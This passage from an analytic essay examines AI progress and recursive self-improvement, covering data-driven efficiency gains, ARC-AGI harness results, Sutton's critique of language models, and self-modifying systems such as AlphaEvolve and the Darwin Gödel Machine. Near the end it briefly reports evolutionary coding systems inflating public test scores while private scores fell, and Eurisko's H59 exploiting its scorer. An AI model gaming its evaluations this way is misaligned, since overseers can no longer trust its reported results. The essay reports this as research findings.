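The cause of the gain is less clear. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times more efficient. He doubts that their algorithms differ enough for that. He thinks most of the improvement came from better data, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages, but they now filter and rewrite much of the text and commission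 new text as well. Millidge notes that two companies that label data for AI developers each have revenue of around $1 billion.

Better data does not fit neatly under either explanation. The compute-scarcity explanation covers a shortage of data, but these developers improved the data by choosing what a model should learn from, which is closer to design. Some of the improvement also relied on computing used to train other models. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the performance of the larger BERT with 3% of the training computing, but it learned from BERT's output, which required training BERT first. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some efficiency gains appear only on large computers.

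Even so, the estimates count against the view that computing accounts for nearly all progress. They are weaker evidence about the 1980s, because every model they cover already had a design that could become more capable with more computing.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of progress, which seemed to almost double in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. One possible cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the apparent change came some months before the first of these models, and the researchers' method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

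### Two results from ARC

The ARC tests measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In early February 2026 the top score was 72.9%, from a system built specially for these puzzles. Within days a model scored 84.6%.

This is the pattern Sutton described, but both explanations predict that purpose-built systems will lose their lead. The two entries also differed in their computing and the models they used. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a separate category for entries to its Kaggle competitions, which are purpose-built systems that run under strict computing limits. A fair test of what the purpose-built design added would need similar limits.

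ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how one model did in September 2026 with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

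| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The trained model is the same in every run, so differences in the computing used for training cannot explain any of these results. With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, but even at maximum effort Astra scored 34 points lower than with the other harness and no extra reasoning. The lower-scoring run also cost more, $26,098 against $23,457. Changing the design of the memory raised the score far more here than adding computing during the game.

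OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored poorly. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest records once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. DPLL, the SAT method that kept no record of its failures, had a similar weakness. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score for Sol, but ARC Prize itself ran both tests of Astra.

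The ARC-AGI-2 system and the Provider Adapter are both hand-built additions, but only the first was a way of solving one kind of puzzle. A better model can learn to do without that sort of help. The Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games. It lets the model use its own earlier conclusions, which no model can do if the software has deleted them. Convolution helped vision networks in much the same way.

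The size of the gap is partly specific to OpenAI's models, though. OpenAI trains them to work with their earlier reasoning still available, so they have learned to rely on it, and the Standard harness removes it. A model trained to keep good notes might lose much less without it.

A better model can also partly compensate for a poor harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. This large improvement, despite the harness's weaker memory, counts against the prediction that a faulty system will stall at any size. We don't know how OpenAI trained the two models, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from computing.

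### Is AI research self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or training computing. Below that level, AI can still help to improve AI, but progress slows down unless people keep adding more of these inputs. They boil the condition down to three quantities:

*r* × *e* × 6.5 > 1

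Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and *e* is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' measure. The last quantity is the number of points AI gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

Efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1. The condition then holds if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the current figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that its Claude models made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and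 the researchers think the engineers overestimated the gain. A twofold gain would be only 4.4% a point. To reach 15% a point, the engineers would have to be more than nine times as productive.

However, this conclusion depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency grows sixfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 9%. If efficiency grows tenfold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI research would already be self-sustaining.

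There are two reasons to doubt that it is. First, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Second, Ho argues in the Epoch AI newsletter that some of the measured gain in efficiency comes from larger training runs, so less of it is due to research. He now thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely, though he does not rule it out.

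AI is doing more of the work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, in which the share of working days when contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. When Anthropic compared research decisions by its staff with those of its models, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. But a researcher can spend more on AI without discovering more.

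These trends agree with the prediction that self-improvement strengthens as computing grows, but they can't test it, because the developers also changed the methods.

The most familiar risk is that AI takes over the easy part of the work and then stops. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage 100 times more efficient cuts total computing by 49.5%, and making it infinitely efficient cuts it by 50%, so overall efficiency can at most double until the other stage improves too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to do best at improvements that are easy to check, such as making a given calculation run faster, and worse at finding new network designs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an AI to a robot that has so far picked mostly the low-hanging apples.

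A stall of this kind would be a design fault, because the AI would lack a method for the remaining work. But a shortage of computing could also slow research. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training runs of its models. Researchers need large experiments because some ideas that work in small networks fail in big ones. An AI that thinks of better ideas will still have to test them.

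*From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) measures self-improvement by the work each improvement takes. A system makes a positive "recursive gain" if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Self-improvement is recursive only if such gains continue from one system to the next. None of the trends above would establish this, because improvements can come faster even while each takes more work, as long as the work available grows faster still. The rise in OpenAI's spending would fit that case equally well. Even Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats AI that can build itself as hypothetical, saying it "would be" a major development.

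### Sutton on language models

Sutton doubts that language models follow *The Bitter Lesson*, though many people have used his essay to justify building ever larger ones. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but said they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects that they will reach the limits of that text and that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them. This is the architectural-error explanation applied to language models, since he thinks making them larger would not solve the problem.

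Sutton argued that language models are flawed because they have no goal. A program that learns by reinforcement tries an action and gets a reward that indicates whether the action was good. A model trained to predict text learns what a person would say next, and in ordinary use it gets no signal about whether its answer was right. He also argued that such a model makes no real predictions about the world, because it does not change when something unexpected happens.

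Patel replied that imitation can be a starting point. A model that has learned from text will get some answers right, and developers can reward those answers and build on them. He said models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have at least the goal of solving the problem. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, closer to planning, because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. In a later reply, quoted by the podcast-summary site StationLM, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but which civilisation was not wrong to use.

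The analogy is useful up to a point, but it assumes that a model trained on text can then learn from a different source. Sutton worries that researchers get attached to text.

In the same interview Sutton gave each explanation some support. He recalled that researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods", because they contained no human knowledge, and said that the weak methods had "just totally won". But he said that nothing in the usual training procedure makes a network apply what it has learned sensibly to new cases. He thinks that when a network does this well, it is because researchers tried different representations until they found one that worked. If he is right, the methods that won still depend on human design for one of their most important abilities. He also described his lesson as an observation about 70 years of research that need not hold for the next 70.

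GPT-6 Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 is newer evidence about whether a language model can respond to surprises. In a third harness, which let it run its own code, Astra wrote a route-finding program for a maze game, then added programs for fighting guards and for predicting where patrols would move. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened. With the Provider Adapter harness, which did not have these tools, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. These results are hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that language models make no changes when their expectations fail.

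They don't fully answer Sutton's objection. Astra kept what it learned in its notes, its retained reasoning and its code, while the network stayed as OpenAI had trained it. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world that Sutton wants a system to learn from.

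## What changes when a learned model replaces the hand-written rules?

AM and Eurisko proposed a change, tested it, and kept it if it scored well. Several recent programs do the same, except that a trained language model proposes the changes. Because they keep much of the rest of the old design, they are a partial test of why the old programs stalled.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, built at Google DeepMind, improves a program that a person gives it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user marks the parts of the program that may change and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs any version and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

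1. It picks a parent version from a database of earlier versions, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt for a Gemini language model.
3. The model writes an edit, and AlphaEvolve applies it to the parent.
4. The evaluator scores the new version, which goes into the database.

People designed this cycle and the rules for choosing versions, but a learned model writes the edits and some of the prompt instructions. In some applications, a model also grades qualities that are hard to measure with a program, such as simplicity. AlphaEvolve adds these grades to the scores or uses them to discard versions.

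AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that could also be reused on larger matrices dated from 1969 and needed 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also sped up by 23% a calculation used in training Gemini. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the program slightly sped up the production of its own successor.

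AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, about as many as the battles Eurisko had time to run, but it can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single proposal. Around 100 hours on one modern core is nearly 800 times the computing Eurisko used for all its fleet design.

Novikov and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time, which is called an ablation. On matrix multiplication, the results got significantly worse with only a small language model, and also got worse when every edit started from the original program, so that no version could build on another. The results therefore depended on both the quality of the proposed edits and the cycle of building on earlier versions.

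### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The program improves a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that gives it tools and instructions. The original agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files.

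At each of 80 steps, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents. Another model, OpenAI's o1, examines the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent that then takes a coding test. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to:

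1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here α is the share of test tasks an agent solves, and *n* is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks and has produced no others gets about the same weight as one that solves 50% and has produced nine, so weak agents still have a chance to produce better ones.

Unlike Eurisko, the program cannot edit its control loop, which includes this rule and the archive. It also cannot change the tests or the language models. Even so, only 51% of the new agents could still edit code. The rest did little harm because the archive kept their parents.

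On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, the score rose from 20% to 50%. The best comparable human-designed open-source agent scored 51% on the same tasks. The useful changes included editing part of a file instead of all of it, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best. The second benchmark, Polyglot, has programming exercises in several languages.

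| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification, the original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The system made almost no progress without the archive. With the archive but no self-modification, its SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Agents that had improved themselves seem to have added the other 11, and progress slowed early without them. This is some evidence that improvements lead to further improvements.

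The runs did not cost the same, however. The full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and about $22,000, against about $10,000 each for the versions without an archive or without self-modification. The Polyglot scores in the table come from only 50 tasks, so the gap between 38% and 28% is five tasks. The best agent's score fell to 30.7% on the whole Polyglot benchmark, probably because picking the top scorer from many noisy tests favours lucky agents.

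SWE-bench Verified has also turned out to be a poor test, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The faulty tests affect every version in the table, so they matter more for the absolute scores than for the comparison between versions. A more serious worry is that the agent may only have become better at drawing out memorised answers. However, the agent improved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's 14.2%, which is evidence against this.

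Zhang and colleagues also put different language models into the original and improved agents. The SWE-bench agent had been improved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the Polyglot agent had been tested with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

| Language model | SWE-bench, original agent | SWE-bench, improved agent | Polyglot, original agent | Polyglot, improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
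| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the original agent, but scored 9.5 points higher in the improved agent. As with SAT solvers and faster computers, the better design gained more from the better model. On Polyglot, by contrast, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original agent raised the score to 32.0%, slightly above what 80 rounds of self-improvement had achieved with o3-mini. Switching to the improved agent then raised the Claude models' scores by little more than a point. Most of the improvements on Polyglot therefore seem to have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models.

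### Learning what is interesting

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes the work closest to AM's. Its system, FERMAT, builds mathematical theories with nine hand-written rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures. An existing theorem prover, Z3, tries to settle the conjectures. One of the rules forms statements that some value exists. It turns "*x* times *z* equals *y*" into "there is a *z* such that *x* times *z* equals *y*", which means that *x* divides *y*.

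AM rated its concepts using measures of interest that Lenat wrote. In FERMAT, the measure is a short Python program, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes new versions based on the best earlier ones. FERMAT tests each version by using it to guide discovery for up to 60 seconds and counting how many results it finds from a list that people compiled. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook.

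The table gives the average number found from three starting points. FunSearch is an earlier Google DeepMind method for evolving programs. EvoAbstract, the researchers' own method, adds a library of useful pieces of code that the model extracts from good measures.

| Source of the measure | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | A finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no measure | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
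| Best hand-written measure | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 attempts | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini with FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini with EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The best hand-written measure favoured concepts that took few steps to construct, which fits Lenat's later view that AM had trouble as its definitions grew longer. A learned model alone was not much of an improvement. The best of 64 measures from GPT-4o did about as well as the hand-written one, but worse in the finite field. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did much better when it could build on measures that had already scored well, so building on earlier results made more difference here than using a stronger model.

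EvoAbstract's library sped up early progress, but EvoAbstract finished behind FunSearch from two of the starting points. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the model became locked into the patterns in its library. Eurisko's new slots carried the same risk, because a vocabulary that shortens some definitions can steer the search away from others.

Starting from basic arithmetic, FERMAT could discover prime numbers, but by then its theory was so large that it rarely did anything useful with them. AM got further, to unique factorisation, though it started with 115 concepts. A learned measure of interest did not prevent FERMAT from stalling. The rules that make definitions are still written by hand, and Tsoukalas and colleagues say that getting a program to invent them is an open problem.

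FERMAT is also scored against a list of textbook results, which AM never was. This score depends on already knowing the answers, and nobody can write such a list for undiscovered mathematics. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) still tries to establish what human mathematicians find interesting, so that discovery programs can use it to select their results.

This kind of learning also needs a lot of computing. In one run, the model wrote two measures in each of 64 rounds, and FERMAT tried each measure 16 times. At a minute per trial, the trials add up to 34 hours. If each trial used one modern core, the same work would take about 40 years on a machine running a million instructions a second. A more efficient program than one written in Python would take considerably less time. Even so, Lenat could hardly have tuned AM's measures this way, no matter what proposed the changes.

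### How much does the loop add?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests what an elaborate loop adds when the model stays the same. On nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, it compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, showing the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the previous round, regardless of their scores.

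With a budget of $20 per problem, separate sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts could change. But on these problems, most of the performance came from a good proposer and enough attempts, which seems to conflict with AlphaEvolve's ablations.

The choice of problems may explain the difference. One of AlphaEvolve's two ablation tasks was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice in its prompts, so its loop may explain only part of its lead.

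How people state the problem can matter more than either the loop or the number of attempts. On one problem, AlphaEvolve and all the methods Gideoni and colleagues tested improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method they tested reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts doing similar work with AlphaEvolve itself, spending months finding the constraints and scores that would guide it to valid solutions. Lenat also guided Eurisko by weeding its heuristics, though he did this while the program was running.

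*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the edits made in 121 runs of four such systems. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical constants, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines added during a run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, and most of the other attempts were dead ends. In programming contests, the typical run stopped improving about halfway through its 100 steps.

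Some of the gains were also false. On the contest problems, two of the four systems often raised their public test scores while doing worse on the private tests that decide the contest. H59 had exploited Eurisko's scoring system more crudely.

In most of these systems, people still write the rules for which versions to keep and which one to change next. EvoX, one of the four systems Pelleriti and colleagues studied, is an exception because it adapts its search strategy during a run. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, has a better rule for choosing agents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it judges each agent by all of its descendants. This addresses the original's doubtful assumption that the agent best at coding tasks is also the best at improving agents.

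Hyperagents comes closest to what Lenat wanted among the successors from 2026. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as making the modification procedure editable, with gains in several domains. The paper calls the result fully open-ended, but that term describes what the program may change, not how long it keeps improving. We would have to compare Hyperagents with a copy whose modification procedure was frozen to credit the gains to this extra freedom.

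### What comes with the model

Replacing hand-written edits with a language model changes the design, the computing and the data at once. The model is a neural network instead of a set of rules. Training it took vastly more computing than Eurisko had, and figures such as $20 or $22,000 don't include that training. The model also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including code and mathematics.

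Programmers already knew the Darwin Gödel Machine's best ideas, such as editing a few lines at a time or trying a problem more than once. A model trained on their writing can suggest such changes directly, whereas Eurisko would have had to find them by search. The new programs' success therefore also fits Lenat's later view that his discovery programs lacked knowledge.

Weaker models usually differ from stronger ones in design, computing and data, so using a weaker model doesn't separate these causes. FunSearch used millions of proposals from small models, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands from better ones. This suggests better proposals can replace a lot of sampling, but AlphaEvolve also uses fuller prompts, makes larger edits and tests each version for longer.

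None of the three projects ran the most useful comparison, which would keep AlphaEvolve's cycle and evaluator but use hand-written edits like Eurisko's, with as many attempts as the same money would buy. Koza's genetic programming comes close because it used random edits and a reliable score, but it was applied to different problems. Researchers could also train two models of the same design, one with less computing and the other without any text about code or mathematics, and test each in the same cycle.

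So far, the results are evidence against the broadest form of the architectural-error explanation, that any program built around proposing, testing and keeping changes was bound to fail. They suggest that the problem lay in particular parts of the old design, such as blind edits and unreliable scores. They do not show whether Eurisko's own edits would have been good enough with a million times more attempts.

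### Symbolic checkers

Hand-written symbolic programs still do one job in these systems extremely well, checking whether an answer is correct. AlphaEvolve's matrix method consists of 48 products and instructions for combining them. To confirm that it is exact, a program has to check 4,096 sums of 48 terms each. A Dolphin could have done this in minutes, so the difficulty was in finding the method.

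Such a check lets a language model guess freely, because a wrong guess wastes only the time needed to reject it. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* states that in mathematics, either a computer must be able to confirm the proof or a human expert must certify the result. The Lean proof assistant lets computers confirm proofs in a wide range of mathematics. A person or a model writes the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small trusted program checks every step. Tsoukalas and colleagues want to connect FERMAT to Lean so that FERMAT can work in more complex areas than Z3 allows.

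People still have to check new code when no program can check it exactly. AlphaEvolve sped up part of the attention calculation in a language model by 32%. Its evaluator compared the new code with the old on random inputs, but human experts had to confirm that the code was correct for every possible input.

Checking can also become too slow. FERMAT wastes effort on equivalent definitions, which Z3 could in principle detect, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that checking every pair became impractical as the theory grew. A checker also doesn't help choose what to prove. FERMAT's learned measure scored equality too highly, so the program produced many redundant or empty statements. A theorem prover would accept the true ones just as it would accept an important theorem.
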